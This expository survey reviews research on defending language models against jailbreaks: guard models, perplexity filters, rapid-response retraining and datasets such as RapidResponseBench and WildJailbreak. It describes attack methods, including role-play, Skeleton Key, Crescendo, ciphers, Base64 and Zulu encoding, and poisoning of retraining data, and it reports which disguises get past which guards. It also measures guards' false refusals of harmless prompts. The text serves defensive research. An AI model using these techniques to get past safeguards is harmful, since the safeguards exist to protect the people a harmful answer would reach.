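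Perplexity filters can miss jailbreaks that people write in ordinary language. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 such prompts from public sources, including role-play and hypothetical scenarios, and used them to test safeguards on six open models. The perplexity filter flagged none of the prompts in 3,000 trials, although nobody had designed them to evade it.

Another safeguard, Erase-and-Check, failed on the same prompts despite having a mathematical guarantee. It deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a limit d, and checks each shortened version for harm. If an attacker has added at most d tokens of gibberish to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. This guarantees that the safeguard catches such attacks at least as often as its underlying filter catches plain requests. A role-play prompt has no separable string to delete,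 and Pratap and colleagues found that raising d did not change the attack success rate.

A perplexity filter is a pattern-level safeguard that targets one pattern. It would probably also catch some ciphers, as well as harmless encoded data, because encoded text is improbable.

### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some jailbreaks will always get through. Its test, RapidResponseBench, measures how well a developer can block further attacks after seeing a few successful ones. It uses six attack strategies, each in a form the developer has seen examples of and in a variant the developer has not seen.

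| Strategy | Known form | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the prompt until it works | Adds translation, misspelling and stray characters |
| ReNeLLM | Places the request in a table or program for the model to complete | Places it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks for an agreeable opening |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of compliance | Uses more examples |
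| Crescendo | Moves a conversation gradually toward the harmful request | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a letter-shift cipher or number codes | Uses Morse code |

The researchers ran the attacks on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests, one for the examples, one for the test of known forms and one for the test of variants, so a safeguard could not succeed by memorizing the requests. They protected GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with Llama Guard 2, an off-the-shelf guard model that checked only the prompt.

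To make the imitations, the researchers gave another language model one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model first summarized the jailbreak's strategy, then wrote a new prompt applying it to the new request. The researchers prefilled the start of the model's answer to keep it from refusing, as attackers do. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy across many harmful requests.

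Some imitations no longer asked for anything harmful. One imitation of a Skeleton Key attack ended by asking how to make an emergency warning signal from household items. A classifier trained on such prompts may learn to react to the attack's wording regardless of the question it contains, as Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 seemed to do.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the examples and imitations. Two of these methods show how a text filter differs from a trained classifier.

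The first method used regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, such as "a number, then a dash, then another number". A language model had up to five tries to write a pattern for each jailbreak and each imitation. The researchers kept a pattern only if it matched the attack and none of a set of harmless prompts. The filter blocked any prompt that matched at least one of these patterns.

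The other is to fine-tune the guard model, which means training it further. The researchers trained Llama Guard 2 on 5,000 to 6,000 attack examples and imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts, then adjusted its threshold so that the system refused as often on the training data as it had before.

One of the remaining three safeguards was a simple classifier that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize a text's meaning. Another showed the guard model the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt. The last added a reminder of the model's principles to the end of the user's prompt.

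With one example per strategy, the regular expressions and the fine-tuned guard each cut the attack success rate on known forms by a factor of more than 15. The regular expressions lost far more of their effect on variants than the guard did. Averaged over the models, the guard reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on known forms and 93.6% on variants.

The gap between the two safeguards makes sense because a regular expression matches particular characters. A pattern written for number codes will not match the dots and dashes of Morse code, whereas a guard model may have learned that a prompt containing an encoded request is suspicious. The result fits safety-capability parity, since both safeguards drew on the same attacks and only the guard was a language model. It does not test parity directly, though, because the two differ in much more than sophistication. The classifier that used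 embeddings also lost much of its effect on variants, so a rough summary of meaning was not enough to keep it effective.

The imitations accounted for most of the guard's success. When the researchers trained it on one example per strategy and no imitations, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across known forms and variants. With the full number of imitations, the rate was about 1.3%. The researchers repeated each example in the set without imitations until both training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from more varied prompts and not just more training. The same imitations only halved the attack success rate for the regular expressions and the embedding classifier, and barely helped the added reminder.

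Using a stronger model to write the imitations helped less than writing more of them. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest lowered the attack success rate for the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though some larger models did worse than smaller ones. The other safeguards hardly benefited from stronger models.

All five safeguards refused more harmless prompts than the original system, and the fine-tuned guard had the smallest increase. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT. The researchers had also used WildChat to train the safeguards, and they acknowledge that the guard's result may partly reflect a good fit to that collection. Other filters had already removed inappropriate content from WildChat, so the test provides little evidence about how the safeguards handle harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a request for a violent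 short story or a question about toxic chemicals.

### How new the variants were

Peng and colleagues call the variants "out-of-distribution", but the guard had already seen at least one example of each variant's strategy, along with many imitations. The many-shot variant only makes the prompt longer. The PAIR variant adds translation, misspelling and stray characters, all of which the known form of ReNeLLM already uses. The Crescendo variant combines a gradual conversation with encoding, which the guard had seen in the cipher attacks. Morse code may differ most from the known attacks, but most taxonomies would put it in the same category as the other ciphers.

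The 93.6% reduction is therefore evidence about new variants and combinations of familiar techniques. To measure resistance to a new technique, the researchers could have trained the guard on five strategies and tested it on the sixth. They acknowledge that attackers who know about the method might design attacks to exploit it, and leave that for later research.

Dated records of real attacks give a more natural test, because nobody has to decide in advance what counts as a variant. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Their sources included archived copies of Jailbreak Chat and the collection by Shen and colleagues, which they relabelled. They kept only jailbreaks that people could reuse with any harmful request. A detector trained on the first month of data initially missed 0.2%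 of jailbreaks, but missed 5.5% nine months later.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week on that week's prompts, using labels from the current detector instead of new human labels. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the detector trained only once. Weekly retraining on human labels did no better.

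This works because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so most of one week's prompts were close enough to the previous week's for the detector to label them correctly. When the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month's, the detector made more labeling mistakes and carried them into later rounds of training. At a threshold that flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, it then caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% when retrained on human labels.

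The slow change may partly reflect how Piet and colleagues built the dataset. They sampled prompts from Jailbreak Chat in proportion to their votes, so popular older prompts could keep reappearing. They also left out multi-turn conversations and machine-optimized attacks, and they expect their method to fail if an entirely new technique suddenly appears.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of training a classifier on machine-written imitations of known attacks. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts that outside testers had written to break an earlier classifier and split them by date. It trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

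This is stronger evidence than the six prepared variants, because the testers chose their own techniques. But both halves came from the same exercise, and many testers probably kept refining ideas they had already tried. They were also attacking the earlier classifier, so they had no chance to adapt to the retrained one.

The retrained classifier also flagged more harmless questions. False refusals on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks the classifier had begun to block more general biology and that training on more harmless biology questions would probably help. The increase suggests that a test on everyday messages, like the one with WildChat, can miss false refusals in the fields where a safeguard is most active.

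### Finding new attacks

A developer has to find a jailbreak before imitating it. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognize a harmful answer after sending it, though not quickly enough to stop it. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic adopts their method for Claude Opus 4 and lists three ways of finding attacks. It pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, checks past conversations with classifiers too slow to use during a chat, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets.

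Piet and colleagues built a system that searches for new jailbreaks automatically. It starts with prompts whose answers OpenAI's moderation service judged harmful. For each one, a language model separates the harmful request from the surrounding text. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into that text, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a reusable jailbreak.

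At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, this system missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, while the weekly retrained detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. But the system caught some machine-optimized attacks that the detector missed, because it examines a prompt's effect on the model rather than its wording. In effect, it uses a content scheme to find jailbreaks so that the developer can train a pattern-level safeguard to block them. If the moderation service does not detect a harmful answer, the system never examines the prompt.

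Retraining on attackers' prompts also gives attackers a way to corrupt the training data. *Rapid Poison* shows that an attacker can do this through the step that generates imitations of those prompts, making the new classifier block harmless requests of the attacker's choosing or miss jailbreaks.

### Responding in time

Once Anthropic has examples of an attack, it can train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, although deploying it can take days. It expects many fixes to take 1 to 10 days each. For attacks that expose a more basic flaw, it allows weeks to months to develop a different safeguard.

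Many defenders are slow to react to attacks, which helps attackers. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied players who attacked one another's defences with prompt injection, a related attack that puts hostile instructions into a model's input. Owners took a recorded action within a week of only 27% of successful attacks on their defences. When they did change their defences, later attacks of the same family succeeded less often.

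In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its commercial model Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass the model's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored access on July 1.

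The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon had reported, so it is comparable to the RapidResponseBench results for known forms, not those for variants. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Suspending the model gave Anthropic more than two weeks in which nobody could use the jailbreak, and developers will rarely have that much time.

Anthropic has since published a draft scale for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks. The scale grades a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can find it. The visible technique doesn't directly affect the grade, so two role-play prompts could receive very different responses.

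Even a fast response comes after at least one jailbreak has succeeded, which is too late if a single answer can cause great harm. Peng and colleagues therefore consider the approach best suited to misuse in which each harmful answer does little damage by itself, or in which an attacker needs the model's help for a long time.

Anthropic argues that biological weapons fall into the slower category. It expects someone with only basic scientific training to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such a person would want a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field. Anthropic expects highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten.

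That estimate is reassuring only if the attacker needs help throughout the project. Someone who prepared the questions in advance might get a complete plan in one day and carry it out without the model. Anthropic says it cannot judge with confidence how likely this is, and it left such short exchanges out of its main analysis.

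## Guard models tested on unfamiliar attacks

Meta, Google, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI have released guard models that anyone can download and put in front of a chatbot. In tests published since 2025, the models' performance depended heavily on the technique used to present a harmful request, even though most classify prompts by content and so should be unaffected by technique. The most striking figures, though, partly reflect the choice of test prompts.

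### What the guards learn to label

Meta made the first Llama Guard by fine-tuning a Llama language model on prompts and responses labeled according to a taxonomy of safety risks. This training teaches the model to give the correct verdict the highest probability as its next token. Llama Guard reads a prompt, alone or with the chatbot's response, and writes either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the category of risk. A developer can replace the list of categories in its instructions without retraining the model.

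These labels form a content scheme. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama Guard's training text was in English and contained no jailbreaks, so the model has to recognize disguised requests from what it learned about plain ones.

*SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the labels of two other guards. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute, judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The refusal label describes the chatbot's behavior, and the other two concern content. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta with 86 million parameters, detects jailbreak and prompt injection attempts, so its labels concern technique. It should block a DAN prompt that asks for a cake recipe but let through a plain request for help with a violent crime,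 which Llama Guard should block.

Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard-8B on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, according to *The Forgotten Shield* (2026). It has an extra verdict, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives it an average F1 score of 90.0 out of 100 on seven English sets of prompts. F1 is high only if a guard catches most harmful prompts and most of the prompts it flags are harmful. The average uses whichever mode did better on each set, but a developer cannot know in advance which mode will do better on real traffic.

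### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections, including the jailbreaks Shen and colleagues gathered. The other 145 were new, and guards were supposed to block 135 of them. Most of the new prompts placed a request in a professional setting, such as academic research or a company's security test.

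The table shows how often nine of the guards gave the right verdict on each set, and how many harmless prompts they allowed overall.

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Fall in points | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 88.0% |
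| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 94.3% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 89.8% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 95.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 97.3% |

Young singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for generalizing best because its score fell by only 6.5 points. But the score had little room to fall, since random guessing would get about 50% on either set. The model also gave the wrong verdict, or none, on a third of the harmless prompts.

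Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B labelled only 12.5% of the harmful prompts safe, so most of its errors on them were probably replies that the scoring software could not read as a verdict. Granite answered the prompt instead of judging it in 11.1% of its replies, and Nemotron did so in 13.6%. Sometimes they wrote the material they were supposed to block. Developers build these guards from chat models, and Young suspects that a chat model's tendency to answer prompts can override the newer task of judging them. The problem may not affect all guards. When Wang and colleagues sent 203 prompt injections to several other guards, none of them stopped judging prompts, although they labelled many of the injections safe.

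The drops in the table also depend on the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that labelled every prompt safe would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a drop of more than 30 points, even though it detected no attacks in either set.

The published totals can be used to correct roughly for the shortage of harmless prompts among the new ones, by estimating what share of the harmful prompts each model blocked. Qwen3Guard-8B blocked about 90% of the public harmful prompts and between 29% and 36% of the new ones, so most of its fall remains after the correction. LlamaGuard-3-8B blocked about 22% of the public ones and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so its 26-point fall comes almost entirely from the shortage of harmless prompts.

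Young also found that smaller guards were more accurate than larger ones from the same family. Across all prompts, ShieldGemma-2B scored 62.4% and ShieldGemma-9B 54.7%, while LlamaGuard-3-1B scored 59.9% and LlamaGuard-3-8B 48.4%. Young suggests that larger guards may memorize more of the public prompts. However, ShieldGemma-9B did slightly better than the 2B version on the new prompts. LlamaGuard-3-1B did far better than the 8B version on them, but it also rejected many more harmless prompts, so it may just flag more prompts of every kind.

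The wording of a guard's instructions can affect accuracy more than the guard's size does. Across seven sets of instructions, ShieldGemma-2B's overall accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a much larger difference than between the two ShieldGemma models. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one point. Young takes this consistency as a sign that Qwen3Guard understands harm rather than just matching patterns, but the same guard had the largest drop on the new prompts.

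### Why the best guards did worse on the new prompts

One possible explanation is benchmark leakage, meaning that developers trained the guards on the public prompts or close copies of them. Young considers this likely but says the results cannot prove it. Leakage could explain the high scores of Qwen3Guard and WildGuard on the public prompts. It explains the other guards' results less well, because many of them missed jailbreaks that had been public for about two years. On average, the ten guards labelled 46% of the shared jailbreaks safe.

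*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* attributes the difference to memorization. But those 200 prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful, that use no jailbreak technique. A detector built to catch jailbreak attempts is not meant to flag plain harmful requests, so the zero may come from scoring it against labels for harmful content. Young also counts JailbreakBench as public, so whether a prompt is unseen depends on the guard being tested.

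Few of the new prompts used a new technique, which weakens another possible explanation, that the guards had overfitted to familiar techniques. Presenting a request as research was already on Liu and colleagues' 2023 list, and some of the new prompts just told the model that it was DAN or in developer mode. A pattern-level scheme would class most of the new prompts as variants of known patterns.

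The remaining explanation is that harm in the new prompts was less explicit. The guards labelled 87% of the business-framed prompts and 74% of the research-framed ones as safe, compared with 8% to 24% of the plain JailbreakBench requests, depending on the category. Some of the new prompts read like ordinary questions, such as which household chemicals people should never mix or how an organization would detect a disinformation campaign. In another, a bereaved customer asks for a late refund.

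Young reports that annotators agreed closely on the labels for these prompts, which means they applied the same standard, but a guard may apply a different one. For example, a refund request might break a shop's rules, but a guard designed to detect violence, weapons and hate would not be expected to block it. Many of the new prompts would also fit Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict, which Young does not mention when describing the scoring.

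Less explicit harm and some doubtful labels therefore probably explain much of the fall, and leakage may explain part of the rest. How much each contributes is uncertain because there were only 145 new prompts, and Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed. To separate the effect of a disguise from the effect of the request, a tester has to present the same request with and without the disguise. Maple and colleagues recommend this pairing because they regard a system's baseline safety and its resistance to jailbreaks as related but separate properties.

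### The same requests in different forms

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, using 100 unsafe prompts and three rewrites of each. Llama Guard blocked 72% of the plain prompts, 50% when the request was split into fragments inside a role-play template, 20% when it was placed inside program code, and 12% when it was encoded in Base64. Because the underlying requests were the same in every version, subtler harm or doubtful labels cannot explain these differences.

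The same group ran a larger test for *DecipherGuard*, with 1,879 unsafe requests and ten techniques. Llama Guard blocked 82% of the plain requests and 57% of the disguised ones. Its rate varied widely between techniques, and it blocked only 3% of requests in Base64, 5% in a letter-shift cipher and 33% in Zulu. OpenAI's moderation service, which also classifies by content, blocked 77% of the plain requests and 39% of the disguised ones.

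A content scheme ignores technique, but the guard that applies it still has to read the request. Wei and colleagues did not test the parity argument's claim that a filter will miss harm in forms it cannot read, but these results support it. The results do not show how much harm would follow, because the researchers sent the prompts only to the guards, and a missed prompt does no damage if the chatbot can't read the cipher either.

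Wang and colleagues did include the chatbot, testing 13 guardrail configurations against nine kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B. They recorded how many prompts got past the guardrail and how many produced a harmful answer. The table gives the share of prompts that got past each of three guards when the guard read only the prompt.

| Attack | Llama Guard | WildGuard | Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks shared by users | 56% | 3% | 0% |
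| Known templates altered by software | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG strings | 39% | 2% | 8% |
| Prompts refined by another model | 46% | 6% | 94% |
| Requests split into less suspicious parts | 84% | 50% | 94% |
| Requests in Bengali | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Conversations that approach the request gradually | 97% | 76% | over 99% |

Prompt Guard blocked all 1,000 shared jailbreaks but almost none of the attacks in the last four rows. It detects techniques, so it has little to detect in a harmful request in Bengali, which contains no suspicious instructions. WildGuard did much better than Llama Guard on the shared jailbreaks. Both classify content, so the scheme alone does not determine how well a guard detects disguised requests. WildGuard's developers may have trained it on more jailbreaks similar to these.

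The rates of harmful answers are much closer together. Without a guard, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 23.7% of the attacks, averaged over the nine kinds. Adding Llama Guard to check prompts reduced this to 22.7%, Prompt Guard to 16.3% and WildGuard to 14.3%. Llama Guard blocked about 30% of the attack prompts but prevented few harmful answers, probably because Llama 3 would have refused most of those prompts anyway. Nearly all the Bengali requests passed Llama Guard, but only 4.4% of them got a harmful answer. A guard's miss rate can therefore greatly overstate the danger to users, and a guard is most useful when it blocks attacks that the chatbot would not refuse.

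GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict on the prompt, had the lowest average, 13.5%, but was among the slowest. Stronger guards also caused false refusals. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful when it read only the prompt, and fewer than 5% when it also read the response.

### Decoding the prompt first

A developer can help a content-based guard by turning the prompt back into plain language. DecipherGuard first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the prompt is in Zulu and, if so, translates it into English with Google's translation service. Otherwise, it tries each possible letter shift until a language detector recognizes the result as English. Llama Guard then classifies the decoded text.

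Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a square table of weights W with h rows and columns, the new weights are

W′ = W + AB

where A has h rows and r columns, and B has r rows and h columns. Here h is 4,096 and r is 8, so A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. The researchers used 940 jailbreak prompts for this training, all labelled unsafe, and tested the result on 15,032 others.

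Llama Guard alone blocked 57.7% of the jailbreaks in this comparison. Decoding raised the figure to 76.2%, fine-tuning raised it to 92.3%, and the two together raised it to 94.1%. However, the training and test prompts used the same ten techniques, and some of the same harmful requests may also have appeared in both sets under different disguises. The 92.3% is therefore comparable to the results for known forms in RapidResponseBench, and is weak evidence of how well the model would block a new technique.

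Decoding needs no examples of attacks. It lets the guard use its existing ability to recognize harmful requests, and it added only 38 milliseconds to a check that took about a third of a second. But its coverage is narrow, because someone has to write a decoder for each format. The procedure translates only Zulu, so it would leave the Bengali requests in the comparison by Wang and colleagues untranslated. It also stops after the first successful step, so it depends on the attacker using one disguise at a time.

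Yang and colleagues measured false alarms on 2,000 ordinary instructions and combined them with the blocking rate in a single score:

√(blocking rate × (1 − false alarm rate))

The false alarm rate, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.1% for Llama Guard alone and about 1% for DecipherGuard. Nearly all of the increase appears to come from the fine-tuning. A rate of 1% is low, but it was measured on ordinary instructions, which do not include harmless role-play or encoded data. A guard trained only on examples labelled "unsafe" is more likely to block those.

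### Updating the guard on unusual prompts

AdaptiveGuard treats an unusual prompt as a possible new attack and trains on it without trying to decode it, so it needs no list of attack formats. Yang and colleagues built it from GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 137 million parameters, and trained it on about 19,000 short prompts labeled safe or unsafe.

To decide whether a prompt is unusual, AdaptiveGuard takes the numbers f(x) that represent the prompt x inside the model. It then measures how far they lie from the average for each class c, safe or unsafe:

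d(x, c) = √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c))

Here μ_c is the class average, and Σ describes how the numbers vary among ordinary prompts. Dividing by this variation gives more weight to differences where ordinary prompts are nearly alike. The system flags a prompt as unusual and updates the guard with LoRA if the prompt's distance from even the nearer class exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that 1% of the training prompts exceeded it.

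In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks in ten forms and 954 ordinary prompts, the detector caught about 95% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts. The researchers had trained it to tell ordinary prompts from unusual ones using 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection, which may have included some of the same techniques, so the ten forms were not necessarily new to it.

Yang and colleagues then fed the flagged jailbreaks to the guard one at a time and tested it on 50 others of the same form. AdaptiveGuard reached its best blocking rate after a median of two updates, while Llama Guard, updated the same way, took four. Base64 and Zulu took longer than role-play templates. In another experiment, a single guard learned all ten forms in turn and blocked every test prompt of each form.

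A guard that blocked everything would also have stopped all of these prompts, so AdaptiveGuard's handling of ordinary prompts matters too. Its F1 score on them stayed at about 85%, compared with 80% for the updated Llama Guard. But 640 of the 954 ordinary prompts were unsafe. If F1 has its usual meaning, with unsafe prompts as the positive class, a guard that labelled all 954 unsafe would score 80%. Either guard could therefore have refused many safe prompts and still received its score.

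The method also relies on unusual prompts being harmful. In the experiments, every prompt used for an update was a jailbreak, but real users also paste in code, encoded data and text in uncommon languages. If the system labelled all of these unsafe, it would soon learn to block them. Yang and colleagues did not test harmless text in such formats. A person or another model would have to check the flagged prompts before they were used for an update. Otherwise, an attacker could corrupt the guard by sending odd but harmless prompts, a risk that *Rapid Poison* demonstrated for guards retrained on observed attacks.

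AdaptiveGuard also complicates the parity argument. A model as small as GPT-2 probably cannot decode Base64, but it learned to block Base64 prompts because it only had to recognize the format. As a result, it probably also refuses harmless requests in Base64.

### A taxonomy in the guard's instructions

A developer can also describe jailbreak techniques in a guard's instructions, without retraining it or writing decoders. When Giarrusso and colleagues did this with GPT-5, its detection rate on 91 successful jailbreaks by students rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. For each conversation, GPT-5 either named a jailbreak technique or answered "benign".

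Because GPT-5 judged the same conversations both times, the researchers could count how many verdicts changed.

| | Detected with the taxonomy | Missed with the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Detected without it | 58 | 2 |
| Missed without it | 13 | 18 |

The taxonomy gained 13 detections and lost 2, for a net gain of 11. If it had made no difference, gains and losses would have been equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats the 91 conversations as independent, but only 48 students took part. Some of the conversations probably came from the same student trying similar tricks, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker.

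The largest gain, 29 percentage points, came on attempts to make the model state falsehoods. A false statement can be about any subject, so a list of forbidden topics would have helped little, but GPT-5 could look for the manipulative techniques described to it.

GPT-5 was much worse at naming techniques than at noticing attacks. In a separate task, it read the conversation up to the model's final reply and had to identify the techniques that were about to succeed. At the broadest level of the taxonomy, it identified 22% without help and 26% when given the taxonomy. At the two finer levels, the share rose from 14% to 20% and from 17% to 23%. The taxonomy may therefore have helped mainly by making GPT-5 more suspicious. Giarrusso and colleagues did not compare the taxonomy with a general warning to watch for manipulation, which might have worked just as well.

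A detector that flags more readily could also produce more false alarms, which a test containing only attacks cannot measure. Giarrusso and colleagues consider wrongly blocked prompts less serious than missed attacks, but on a service where nearly every conversation is harmless, flagging an additional 12% of conversations would make the detector unusable for automatic blocking.

The test also included no techniques that were new to the taxonomy, which the researchers had refined using attacks from the same student sessions. To test detection of unfamiliar attacks, they could remove one family of techniques, such as persuasion, from GPT-5's instructions and check whether it still detects more attacks of that kind than it does with no taxonomy.

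## Safety training on tactics collected from real users

A classification of jailbreak techniques can also supply training examples for the chatbot itself. In June 2024, researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other institutions published the largest open attempt at this. They collected thousands of tactics from real conversations and used them to write about 160,000 jailbreak-style prompts, nearly half of which asked for nothing harmful. A model trained without these harmless prompts refused more than half of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts in a later test. The same tendency to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks may explain why, in October 2026, three large models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests.

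### Extracting tactics from chat logs

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Jiang et al., 2024) takes its tactics from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of chatbot conversations. Nobody had asked these users to attack anything, so the logs show what people try on their own.

The researchers first kept single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation service had flagged the prompt or the response. They then sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept only the prompts whose new responses Llama Guard judged harmful. About 16,850 prompts remained. The second filter probably removed many ciphers, because a small model can't answer a request it can't decode.

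The researchers then read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. For every prompt in the collection, GPT-4 stated the plain request behind it, listed the tactics it recognized, and defined any that seemed new. It found 105,438 instances of tactics, about six per prompt.

Many of these instances were the same tactic under different names. To merge them, Jiang and colleagues converted each definition into an embedding and grouped definitions with similar embeddings, which left 5,688 clusters. They grouped parts of prompts by meaning, so a single prompt can contribute to several clusters, whereas Shen and colleagues had grouped whole prompts by wording. Some of the tactics had received little attention before, such as opening with a content warning, blaming the model in advance for refusing, or presenting the harm as a joke.

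The figure of 5,688 probably overstates the number of distinct techniques, because it depends on how similar two definitions must be to count as one. It also reflects sample size. The 666 jailbreaks from the collection by Shen and colleagues yielded 510 clusters, more per prompt than the chat logs did. A comparison with existing safety data is more informative. In 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public safety-training set, GPT-4 found only 66 clusters and fewer than two tactics per prompt. Training on such data exposed models to few prompts like the ones people were writing.

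### Recombining the tactics

To make a new attack, the researchers drew several tactics at random and had a language model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. Two small classifiers discarded rewrites that had changed the subject or were no longer harmful. Some of the imitations in RapidResponseBench had this fault.

On 159 harmful requests, this method jailbroke GPT-4 about as often as PAIR (80% and 79%), but it was better at finding several different attacks on the same request. The researchers measured how often each method found one, two, three, four or five clearly different successful attacks within 30 tries. The average of these five rates was 60% for the new method and 45% for PAIR. Variety is useful in training data because a model trained on only one successful wording may learn just that wording.

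The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 261,534 prompts with responses, in four parts.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 direct requests, with refusals | 50,050 questions that sound dangerous or touch on sensitive subjects, with helpful answers |
| Jailbreak form | 82,728 harmful requests rewritten with tactics, with refusals | 78,706 harmless requests rewritten with tactics, with helpful answers |

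GPT-4 wrote the plain harmful requests to cover 13 categories of risk. GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral then rewrote them using two to seven tactics per request. The dataset therefore combines a content scheme for the harmful requests with a pattern-level scheme for the disguises. Each disguised request has the same refusal as its plain version, so the training encourages the model to respond to both the same way.

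The harmless requests in jailbreak form keep the model from learning a shortcut. If every training prompt that assigns a role or invents special rules were paired with a refusal, the model could get all of these examples right by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, without working out what the prompt asks for. Claude v1.3 may have learned something similar, since it refused a harmless question inside some role-play prompts. If half of the jailbreak-form prompts are harmless, the shortcut fails on that half, and the model has to use the content of each request to tell harmful ones from harmless ones.

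### Training with and without the harmless prompts

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that had no chat training. They used 300,000 general instructions and 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, 50,000 from each of the dataset's four parts. Before training, they removed refusals from the general instruction data because some responses began by refusing and then complied.

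They also trained models on only some of the four parts. The table shows how often each model answered plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and how often two sets of jailbreaks succeeded against it. One set contained 2,000 new prompts made the same way as those in WildJailbreak, and the other contained DAN-style prompts from the collection by Shen and colleagues. The last column shows false refusals on 250 harmless prompts in jailbreak form.

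| WildJailbreak parts used in training | Plain harmful requests | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN-style attacks | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Both plain parts | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Both jailbreak-form parts | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful jailbreak-form part only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |

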